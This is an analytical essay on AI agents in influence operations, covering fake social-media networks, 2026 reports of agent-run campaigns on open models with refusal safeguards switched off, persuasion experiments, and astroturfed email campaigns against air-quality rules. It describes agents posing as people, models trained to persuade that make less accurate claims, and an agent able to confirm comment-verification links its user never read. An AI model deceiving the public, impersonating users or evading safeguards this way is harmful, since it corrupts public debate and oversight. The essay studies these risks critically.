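An operator registers accounts or buys them in bulk. An account with no photograph, friends or past looks suspicious, so the operator might give it a home town, some followers and a few months of posts about football before using it to post about the intended subject. The accounts also like, share and answer one another's posts, which makes the posts look popular to readers and to the site's ranking algorithm. The operator watches which posts draw a response, produces more like them, and replaces any accounts the platform removes.

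Simple scripts could do the mechanical parts of running a fake account network long before AI agents existed. A script can register accounts, publish a text at nine every morning or share whatever a leading account posts. But it can't answer a stranger's question, and its accounts tend to behave alike, which makes them easier to catch. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compares these older networks to megaphones.

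Fake accounts used to need people to hold conversations. In *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*, Swed and Giemza describe the hundreds of workers who ran bots and fake accounts from St Petersburg to influence the 2016 US election. If one worker can run ten accounts, a network of 10,000 needs 1,000 workers, who cost money and may talk to journalists.

A language model can write in 10,000 voices, and an AI agent can also operate the accounts. Lawfare devoted a podcast to leaked plans for such a system from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The plans describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that gathers millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. Because the documents only describe what the system was meant to do, we can't tell from them whether its personas fooled anyone.

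### What Twitter users saw in 2016

The best-studied network belonged to the Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government. Its accounts posed as Americans, and investigators generally agree that it wanted to help Donald Trump and deepen political divisions. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) measured who received the agency's posts and whether those people's views changed.

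The researchers studied 1,496 American Twitter users who had agreed to share their account details. The polling company YouGov surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts from accounts the respondents followed and searched for posts by accounts that Twitter later identified as state-run.

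They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post on Twitter in the eight months before the election. But 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. The respondents' feeds contained about 787,000 posts from foreign campaigns, 86% of them Russian. So the feeds of about 15 people averaged more than 30,000 Russian posts over the period, while those of the least exposed 90% averaged about ten.

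Those posts were also far outnumbered. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, most of whom presumably needed no persuading to vote for Trump, received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more exposure had changed more between surveys. They looked at opinions on eight issues, such as the border wall, at how far apart people thought the candidates were, and at how people voted. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and any of these. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, they could rule out a relationship stronger than 0.2 standard deviations. They could not rule out a modest effect, such as the 0.17 standard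 deviation effect on feelings towards the other side in the experiment on Twitter's engagement algorithm.

The result for votes is more informative. Exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. If the true figure was a rise of 0.78 and every change was a switch from Hillary Clinton to Trump, the margin would have shifted 1.56 points toward Trump among Twitter users. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so the shift across the whole electorate would have been about 0.33 points, assuming Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else. That is less than the 0.77 points by which Trump won Wisconsin, one of the three close states that gave him the presidency.

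This calculation accounts for chance but not for bias. The Russian posts were not randomly assigned, so people who received many of them differed from people who received few. The researchers compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones, which removes fixed differences between people but not changes over time. For example, a growing interest in politics could have led someone both to follow new accounts and to form new opinions. The estimates also depend mostly on heavily exposed people, who were largely committed Republicans, so the study could have missed an effect on undecided voters.

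The study covered only posts on Twitter, and its data did not show which posts people read. It did not cover the hacking of political opponents or Facebook, which estimated that 126 million people could have seen Russian content on its platform over two years. It also measured only individual voters, so it would have missed any influence through journalists who quoted fake accounts as the voice of the public. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

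In Russia's 2016 campaign, 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the exposures. If the operators had run ten times as many of the other accounts, with the same success, total exposure would only have doubled. By election day, 75–80% of exposures came through shares by ordinary users rather than from following a Russian account. AI agents make it cheap to add accounts, but they would increase total exposure much more if they could make the typical account as successful as the top 1%.

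### Campaigns that agents ran themselves

In September 2026, The New York Times reported that agents had taken over most of the work. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) draws on interviews with US officials and security researchers to describe campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel. The operators downloaded Chinese AI models, which anyone may modify, and used them to build hundreds of agents. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events.

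The officials called it one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. In most cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse. The people who knew about the campaigns described them as crude.

*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a syndicated version of the article, reports that Iran's campaign ran in the first half of the year. The accounts posed as Americans in major cities, spread popular memes and anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. Nearly 80,000 people followed them.

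That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number of accounts, since it could come from 80 accounts with 1,000 followers each or 8,000 accounts with ten each. Some followers may have been fake, and others may never have read the posts. But the audience could also have been larger than 80,000, because in 2016 most people who received Russian posts did not follow the accounts that wrote them.

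US officials and researchers traced the two Israeli campaigns to private companies. One was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents replied to discussions of Israel's coming election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. A US security official put the number of accounts in the thousands. According to the Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of the investigation, IntelEye co-founder Maor Sellek called the work defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models. The company said it had bought 10,000 accounts and given agents control of them, but only about 1,000 were operational. It said the agents left comments to boost engagement, without much success.

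Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but an operator who only wanted to stir up a quarrel might do the same. IntelEye has an obvious interest in making the project sound modest. If its figures are right, though, the company bought the accounts instead of leaving that stage to agents, and nine out of ten didn't work. Platforms may therefore slow such networks more by making working accounts scarce than by only looking for bad posts.

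The Times traces the Chinese campaign to the state but says little else about it, and most of the newspaper's evidence comes from anonymous officials. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* also cites a report by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026, Meta called attackers' experiments with AI a "technically significant development" and identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns, but gave no details. None of this evidence includes a comparison group, so it shows that agents can run a network with little human help but doesn't show that they changed anybody's mind.

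These networks also expose a gap in the controls on agents' permissions. Claude Code's automatic check works because Anthropic supplies both the agent and the check. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that an operator can run an open model on private hardware, where no company can shut it down. Only the platforms can then refuse the agents' actions, but to a platform, an agent posting a comment looks like a new user.

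### Forged letters and bylines

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that relied much less on agents. Both used ChatGPT, and OpenAI banned their accounts.

The Russian operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they set up a Social Research Center, which they appeared to control through an invented person. The center hired real people in Latin America, who apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Fact-checkers looked into some of the resulting stories, and officials publicly denied some of them.

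An official denial shows that someone in government thought the claim worth answering, a response most fake accounts never get. It doesn't show that the public believed the claim, and the denial may have spread it further. It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. The operators also had a reason to exaggerate their successes in those reports.

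The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names, published or republished by about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these drew few likes, views or replies.

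Commenting on a post and pitching an article to an editor were both ordinary actions, open to anyone. But an accepted article reaches an audience that already trusts the publication, while a commenter has to attract readers. If an agent sent 1,000 pitches and 1% succeeded, it would place ten articles, and no editor would know about the other 999 pitches. However, editors talk to writers, ask for changes and sometimes check who they are. Seven identities in about a dozen outlets is also still a small operation.

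OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. It put the Russian operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Networks that mostly post have spread less. OpenAI found that a campaign from China criticising American data centres had not spread meaningfully beyond the network's own activity. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI is not neutral, because it has tried to raise money for data centres. That interest might have led it to blame foreigners for opposition to data centres, so its low rating is somewhat more believable. But a company that sells AI models may also prefer to report that people who misused them achieved little.

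Engagement is also a poor measure of influence and can overstate or understate it. In one earlier case, OpenAI found posts on X with around 10,000 views each, but the network had used ChatGPT to write many of the comments. In another, OpenAI counted about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos, some with an AI newsreader, but saw no sign that anyone had reshared or cited them. A post may also affect hundreds of people who never click on anything.

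OpenAI concluded that the two October operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, with some of the work made easier. That may be true of operators who use ChatGPT but much less true of operators in general. Someone who wants agents to run thousands of fake accounts without supervision has good reason to choose an open model, and OpenAI would never see the attempt. OpenAI's reports and the Times investigation are compatible because they cover different groups of operators.

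### Can agents fake a consensus?

Schroeder and colleagues argue that the failure of the 2016 posts is a poor guide to future campaigns, because human labour, blunt messages and slow revision limited the Russian accounts, and language models remove those limits. They expect "swarms" of agents that coordinate with one another, find and join receptive communities, vary their writing style to avoid detection, test messages continuously and stay in place for months.

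They expect the first effect to be a faked consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, as the artificial upvotes on the news site showed. Suppose twenty accounts oppose a new road in a parents' group, a cycling forum and the comments of the local paper. A reader may take them for twenty independent judgements. If one operator runs all twenty, they count as exactly one under the formula used for correlated forecasts, even if every comment is polite, relevant and accurate.

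The number of fake comments needed to make one side look dominant depends on how many real people are talking. If a discussion has 40 real comments, evenly split, 20 fake ones are enough to create a two-to-one majority. If it has 40,000, the operator needs 20,000, and readers will see only a few of them. Agents are therefore more likely to succeed in a neighbourhood group, or in the inbox of a public body that rarely hears from residents, than in an argument about a presidential election.

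Schroeder and colleagues' warning about swarms is a forecast, which they support with evidence about its parts, such as models' ability to write convincingly. The 2016 study they cite did not test whether a shortage of labour limited the Russian accounts. More labour would have increased the number of posts, but it would have done less to change who saw them. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans because it depends on whom people follow and what their friends share. Agents might spread exposure more widely by joining other communities, but only if people there accept them.

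Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that a swarm can't improve through continuous testing without measurable feedback. A large network could easily get the roughly 2,300 views per message needed to reliably distinguish a message that 2% of viewers reply to from one that 1% reply to. But a reply doesn't show whether its writer has changed their mind. Insults often get more replies than arguments do, so a network that learned from replies might become very good at provoking people. Attendance and purchases are easier to observe than beliefs, so an agent that sends reminders gets better feedback than one that argues.

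In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) distinguishes AI's effect on the making of propaganda from propaganda's effect on people. She writes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that questions remain about whether these campaigns influence public opinion. In her opening examples, which concern production, Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles in bulk.

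Officials' fears before the US midterm elections were also about producing campaigns. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported in October that they worried about foreign governments using AI to plan large campaigns against the elections, although it was not clear that any were doing so. Using AI to plan, translate and write reports makes a campaign cheaper. An operator can use the savings to run more campaigns, but running more won't help if each has no effect.

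### Changing the subject

A campaign may succeed by changing what people discuss, even if it changes no one's opinion. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University about their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign. Storm-1516 invents a story, places it online and uses influencers to pass it to communities that are likely to believe it. Real people then repeat the story without knowing where it came from.

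Over a year and a half, Linvill, Warren and their colleagues followed 11 false stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. The stories contained distinctive words, so the researchers could measure what share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy also contained those words before and after each story appeared. For example, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before a story claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of jewellery there. In the week after its release, a story accounted for an average of about 8% of the posts mentioning him.

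This method has an advantage over counting likes, because the share before the release serves as a comparison. But it may overstate the campaign's success, because it also counts posts that call the Cartier story a lie and posts by the campaign's own accounts and influencers. The stories were also well documented, and people are more likely to document a story that spreads than one that nobody notices. Storm-1516 relied on influencers who already had followers, which a new network of AI agents would lack.

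Still, 8% of the conversation is far more than the data-centre campaign's posts achieved, and it may matter even if nobody's opinion of Zelenskyy changed. Displacement usually makes a campaign less effective than it looks, but here it can be the purpose, because arguments about a yacht can take the place of arguments about military aid. Linvill adds that politicians may mistake what people talk about for what they believe. An official could then respond to a concern that hardly anyone holds.

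For AI agents, this suggests a more realistic danger than changing many people's minds. A network could raise the same minor complaint in many places until everyone seems to be talking about it. The Clemson result shows that an operator can succeed without persuading anybody, but it doesn't show that agents can make a complaint seem this widespread.

### One message or a long conversation

The Russian posts of 2016 were short texts in a crowded feed, and whether AI-written posts would have more influence depends partly on whether weak writing held the originals back. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 720 messages, written by 24 language models about ten American political issues, on 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than much smaller ones, and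 most of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and stayed on topic. Competent human writers can already do both, so a better model would probably make a single post little more persuasive.

Survey experiments also test messages under conditions that are rare for posts. Participants have agreed to read the message, nothing competes with it, and researchers ask for their opinion immediately afterwards. Political messages usually have much smaller effects outside such experiments. Eady and colleagues cite a field experiment in which targeted advertisements moved opinions on political issues by about 0.01 standard deviations. They also cite a review of 59 experiments, which found that campaign advertising changed votes by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

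Conversations with AI change opinions more than AI-written messages do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Some participants read a 200-word message written by AI, and others talked to the same model. Talking moved opinions about 3 points further on a 100-point scale, roughly 40–50% more than reading did. A month later, 36–42% of the conversations' effect remained.

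Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. The most persuasive models made many factual claims in their answers, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. A short post has no room for that many claims, which is one reason not to apply these results to networks of accounts that post comments.

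Opinions about candidates seem harder to change than opinions about issues. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss research by Rand and others on how conversations with AI affect voters. One of those studies, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), measured these effects before the 2024 US presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. A shift of a few points seldom changes a vote, but the 3.9-point shift was several times what researchers have measured for video advertisements.

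The experiments suggest that AI can influence people more than the 2016 posts did, but mainly when people talk to it at length. Long conversations are difficult for a fake account to get, because most strangers on social media ignore a reply or answer once and leave. Suppose a network posts a million replies and one in a thousand leads to a conversation as effective as the one about Harris. The network would move 1,000 people by about 4 points. A million posts that people merely scroll past would match that total if each moved one reader by 0.004 points, an effect too small for any experiment to detect.

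An AI assistant that people already use doesn't have to find anyone to talk to. If a tenth of the imagined assistant's million users asked it about an election, it would have 100,000 conversations, a hundred times as many as the fake accounts would. The experimental models argued for one side throughout, but an assistant trying to avoid notice could not do that, and its users might stop trusting it if it openly campaigned. A milder slant would presumably have a smaller effect per conversation, but the assistant would still have more influence than the network unless that effect were at least a hundred times smaller.

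## The 20,000 emails to Southern California's air quality board

A campaign to influence a public body needs to sway far fewer people than one aimed at an electorate. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, but only about a dozen board members vote on its rules. Most of them are city and county politicians, and anyone may email them about a proposal. In June 2025, the board rejected two rules on gas heaters after a paid campaign generated more than 20,000 emails against them.

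### From a fee on furnaces to a 7–5 vote

The rules would have set targets for zero-emission furnaces and water heaters, rising from 30% of manufacturers' sales in 2027 to 90% by 2036. The Los Angeles Times' *On 7-5 vote, AQMD rejects gas appliance surcharge* (2025) reports that manufacturers would have paid $100 for each gas furnace and $50 for each gas water heater sold within the targets, and $500 and $250 for those sold beyond what the targets allowed. Nobody would have had to replace a working heater. The district expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths by reducing smog.

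Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades* (2025) describes an earlier, stricter draft that would eventually have required every newly installed furnace and water heater to be zero-emission. In late 2024, the gas utility SoCalGas and a business group called BizFed urged local officials to object. A consultant for BizFed drafted a letter that several local governments copied onto their own letterhead. The district postponed the vote by six months and softened the rules.

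Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran a separate email campaign through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. He and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described it in a sponsored Campaigns & Elections interview, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Clevinger said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region and generated more than 20,000 messages. Klink said they ran two rounds because the district amended the rules halfway through, and that the second produced three times as many emails as the first. If the total covers both rounds, the first produced about 5,000 emails and the second about 15,000. As few as 15,000 people, or 3% of those contacted, could have sent them if everyone who wrote in the first round wrote again in the second.

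Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. On 6 June 2025, after a hearing that lasted five or six hours, the board voted 7–5 against the proposed rules. South Coast AQMD's *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121* confirms that the older rules remain in effect.

### Who sent the emails, and did AI write them?

The campaign became a scandal in February 2026, when the Los Angeles Times published an investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The district's staff had been suspicious of the emails. One thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that others came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders,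 and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent their message, and three knew nothing about it.

Those three replies are good evidence that some emails were sent without permission, although a person might also click a link and forget about it. The replies don't show that 60% of all the emails were fake, because people whose names had been misused had more reason to reply, and invented people could not reply at all. If the 167 people who didn't reply had all sent their emails, only 3 in 172 would be unauthorised, or about 350 of the 20,000. If none of them had, nearly all of the 20,000 would be unauthorised. Both estimates assume that staff picked the 172 at random.

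Contacting more people by the same method would not have helped much. To estimate the share of unauthorised emails to within five percentage points, the district would have needed about 385 replies, which at the response rate it got meant contacting more than 13,000 people. Even then, the replies could have come mostly from people with a grievance. The district would probably have learned more by persistently phoning a few hundred people.

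Klink told the Los Angeles Times that he had used CiviClick to inform residents about the rules' cost and make it easy for them to contact board members. In the sponsored interview, he said the aim was "real emails from real voters". He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid. He is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of SoCalGas. That connection is a reason to ask whether Sempra paid for the emails, but it doesn't show that Sempra did.

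The role of AI is even less clear. Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that CiviClick advertises, among other features, an AI message generator that can vary the subject lines and text. But Clevinger told Takemura that the company had not used such tools in this campaign. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club adviser, was highly sceptical of this denial. Clevinger had earlier boasted of sending personalised messages instead of form letters, but the company could have produced those either with AI or with a template that had a few blanks to fill in.

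Nothing published so far shows that an AI agent took part, although Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that many people believe agents affected the vote. People raised the money, chose whom to contact and planned both rounds, and Clevinger called the work "grueling". The case is therefore evidence about how a public body copes with thousands of ordinary emails, whether people or AI write them. AI agents could do much of the campaign's work by finding likely opponents, explaining the rule to each one and turning a one-line answer into a letter. An agent with access to a user's mailbox could also answer the district's check, and might confirm a message that the user had never read.

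### Did the emails decide the vote?

Klink said CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", and Clevinger said they had won by one vote. But the rules would presumably not have passed on a tie, so the emails decided the result only if they changed at least two votes.

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. They were close to events, but saying that the emails influenced the decision is a weaker claim than saying they reversed it. The agency's staff had also spent two years on the rules and may have found defeat by a suspicious campaign easier to accept than an ordinary defeat. Klink and Clevinger sell campaigns, which gives them a reason to claim success. Others credited different people. Senator Strickland's office credited residents who testified in person. Orange County District 1's *The People finally win with latest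 AQMD ruling* (2025) credited more than 250 people who spoke against the rules, although the Los Angeles Times counted about 250 participants on both sides.

The board had other reasons to vote no. The day before the vote, Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, warned the district that federal energy law overrode the proposals. He cited a 2023 appeals court decision against a gas ban in Berkeley, according to E&E News' *Trump admin threatens to sue Calif. air regulators over gas heater plans*. LAist's *Southern California air quality regulators reject plan* reports that some members gave the federal threat to sue as one reason for voting no.

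Cost came up even more often. McLaughlin (2025), in *Southern California Regulators Reject Plan to Phase Out Gas-Powered Furnaces*, reports that most of the board cited the expense for homeowners and the weakness of the electrical grid. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments also objected, and many board members hold local office. One opponent, Supervisor V. Manuel Perez, explained his vote in *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025), published by his office. He cited the financial burden, the grid and the lack of support from city councils in his area, but did not mention the emails.

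The vote split largely along geographic lines. CalMatters (2025) reports that all six members from Orange County and the Inland Empire (Riverside and San Bernardino counties) voted no. Five of the other six voted yes. This suggests that local politics mattered a great deal. But when the interviewer asked Klink where he was targeting, he talked about Riverside and San Bernardino counties, where much of the region's new housing is going up. If most of the emails came from there, the pattern would also fit his explanation.

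Politicians rarely admit that emails changed their minds, so the board members' silence about the campaign proves little. They knew about the volume, because Nastri told them at the hearing that staff had received about 30,000 comment letters. Carlos Rodriguez of Yorba Linda, who opposed the rules, said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town" over them, according to Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025). He may have got that impression from emails, council meetings or casual conversations with residents.

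The causes may also have overlapped. If a member already had enough reason to vote no, 20,000 emails could have made the choice more comfortable without changing it. The first round of emails arrived before the district amended the rules, so it may have helped to weaken them, and a study of only the final vote would miss any such effect. A spokesperson told Floodlight that the changes responded to stakeholders' concerns about cost, technology and consumer choice, which were the opponents' main themes.

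A dated record of each member's position would best separate these explanations. If seven members had decided to vote no before the first emails arrived, the emails did not decide the outcome. If two members switched after the second round but before Essayli's letter, the letter can't have caused the switch, though the cities' objections still could have. Members' messages to their aides would show whether they had read any of the emails or only heard the total. The email records would show whether members who received more emails were more likely to vote no than colleagues from similar districts.

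Comparisons with other votes are less useful. In 2024, the same board approved a rule phasing out gas heaters for pools and hot tubs. Even if that rule attracted only the usual handful of comments, its approval would be weak evidence for Klink's claim, because pool heaters affect far fewer households and the vote took place before the Trump administration began threatening lawsuits. To isolate the effect of the number itself, researchers could give local politicians the same imaginary proposal and arguments, and tell half of them that 20 people had objected and the other half that 20,000 had. This would show whether large counts sway politicians in general, but not whether one swayed the board in June 2025.

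### Eighty-five letters in the Bay Area

A much smaller campaign in the San Francisco area targeted the Bay Area Air District, which had adopted rules in 2023 to phase out sales of gas water heaters. In 2025, the district received emails that raised concerns about the cost and asked for more economic studies. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company sent at least 85 of them and that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for the work. Ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent the emails. Ten denials among about 85 emails are much stronger evidence of widespread misuse than three among 20,000 in Southern California.

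AI's role is again uncertain. The Common Sense Coalition, a project of the council, ran the campaign on Speak4, a platform that advertises AI features, but the coalition says it did not use AI. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, a newspaper commentary by Nichols, a former head of California's air regulator, was corrected on this point and now includes the coalition's denial.

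In spring 2026, the district's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year, and the council claimed victory. In early October, Green still described the delay as a recommendation. She also found that Chevron had given the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but the council would not say what the money was for. The payment probably did not fund the disputed emails, because the Chronicle had published the residents' denials in March, before that quarter began.

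The emails' effect on the recommendation is also doubtful. By June 2025, the district was already amending the rules to give manufacturers more flexibility. If staff made their recommendation after the Chronicle's report, they knew some of the emails were disputed. Still, the case suggests an operator may not need 20,000 messages. When a technical rule normally attracts almost no letters, a few dozen can look like a local movement, and an AI agent could write that many in minutes.

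### Why officials and reporters care about the number

Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act, the main US law on federal rulemaking, does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The substance of the arguments matters instead. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer comments as federal officials, acknowledge that a high count still attracts attention and can serve as a rough gauge of opinion. The Act does not govern a Californian air district, but politicians on its board have the same reasons to notice a large number of comments.

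Part of the explanation is that reading 20,000 emails at one a minute would take more than eight working weeks, so most people will know only the total. Another part is that writing to an agency used to take some effort. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that this effort helps officials judge what matters to the public. If few people bother to write, each letter suggests that others feel the same way. An elected official who ignores thousands of angry residents may also lose votes at the next election, whatever the law says about comments.

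A paid campaign breaks this connection. If only 10% of the half a million people CiviClick contacted opposed the rules, two in five of those 50,000 opponents would have to write once to produce 20,000 emails. If 60% were opposed, one in fifteen would be enough. The count is compatible with both, so it is better evidence of the campaign's size than of public opinion. Even if every email came from a different person, the senders would make up about 0.1% of the district's population.

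Reporters face a similar problem, because they can print a total more easily than they can check it. In covering the vote, the Los Angeles Times reported more than 14,000 comments and CalMatters reported more than 30,000. CalMatters mentioned that the gas and building industries had pushed for opposition, but readers of either article might still have taken the figure as a measure of local anger.

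Until recently, a person could inflate the comment count on a proposed federal rule without inventing fake commenters. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a flaw in the US government's main website for comments on proposed rules. Anyone who attached a file to a comment could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total. When Marcum and Haddad tested this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. This took only one ordinary form, so limiting the number of submissions or checking for repeated text would not have stopped it.

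Reporters cited the same kind of count, about 500,000 comments, to show public interest in a proposal on federal grants, but the site had posted only about 164,000. On 4 September 2026, the General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form. Six days later, it relabelled the count to make clear that unpublished submissions were included, but it did not correct the old totals. A technical order for one model of aircraft still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad suspect that the counts are inflated but can't prove it. A gap can also have an innocent cause. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, may post one letter to represent thousands of identical ones.

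The flaw shows how easily a false number can reach the news, but there is no sign that it changed an agency's decision. In an earlier case, in 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 20 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. According to Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018), many bore the names of dead people or of living people who had not written them. Marcum and Paine attribute them largely to a bot farm. The FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, but that does not show that the comments persuaded it. The case shows that people could flood a consultation without modern AI. An AI agent could also write every comment differently, as it can for fake social media accounts.

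### What a public body can check

The most thorough public analysis of suspicious comments comes from New Mexico, where Attorney General Raúl Torrez examined all 17,419 comments on an air permit for a data centre planned for Oracle and OpenAI (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments*). More than 10,000 contained the same supportive form letter and came from about 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent only one. About 4,700 others, most of them opposed, came from 17 addresses. Another 22 bore the names of officials and organisations but came from one computer, and several of the officials said they had not written the comments attributed to them.

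Counting comments per address would have flagged most of the opponents and almost none of the supporters, even though residents had complained about the supporting letters. Some said their names appeared on the letters after the project's canvassers had approached them. A community group, on the other hand, might honestly submit hundreds of comments from one office. Torrez said his findings did not establish who was responsible or what they intended. Without the two large groups, only about 2,000 to 3,000 comments remain, so neither side can claim the original total as a measure of support.

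Torrez asked the state's environment department to preserve its records and mark the suspicious comments as unverified. He also wanted the hearing officer to decide whether those comments should count as evidence of public interest, and suggested reopening the comment period if nobody could verify them. The department had already changed its comment portal in August, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

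California has been slower to act. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes a request that the attorney general and several district attorneys find out who was behind the emails to the South Coast board. Takemura reported in March 2026 that no formal investigation had begun. Ohio regulators have done little about apparently fake comments on energy projects, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

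In February 2026, Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, a bill that would let Californian agencies ignore comments generated by AI. It would also clarify that an AI system is not a "member of the public" under the state's laws on open meetings and public records. The principle seems sensible, but agencies may not be able to tell from the text whether AI wrote a comment. The rule would also miss letters that a person forged without AI. An agency that applied it too broadly might discard a comment from a resident who used a chatbot because their English was poor.

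Checking identity is a more direct remedy. The South Coast district has considered a secure portal and human verification for every submission. Planning Magazine also suggests lighter checks, such as asking for a ZIP code, but an AI agent that had its user's address could easily pass these. A confirmation link sent by email would stop someone who had only a list of names, but not an agent with access to the mailbox. Stricter checks, such as official identification, would stop more fakes but would also deter more real people, especially those worried about privacy.

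Verifying every sender's identity would not remove the distortion that comes from choosing whom to ask. Suppose the imagined assistant offered to write to the board only for those of its million users who seemed likely to object. If 20,000 accepted, every email would have a real sender who had approved it. The board would get the same one-sided emails, and neither an identity check nor a forgery law would stop them. The board could ask organised campaigns to disclose who paid for them and how many people they contacted. The 20,000 emails would look less impressive if the board knew that the campaign had asked half a million people.

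Public bodies could also use comments only to collect arguments, and measure how many residents agree by surveying a random sample. Staff could group similar letters and report each point once, however many people made it. About 1,000 survey responses would measure opinion to within roughly three percentage points if the respondents were typical of the region. Most residents know little about furnace rules, so the wording of the questions would matter, and a survey costs more than accepting emails. In October 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, asked for views on how agencies should process comments.

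## Open-source software: how small contributions earn trust and access

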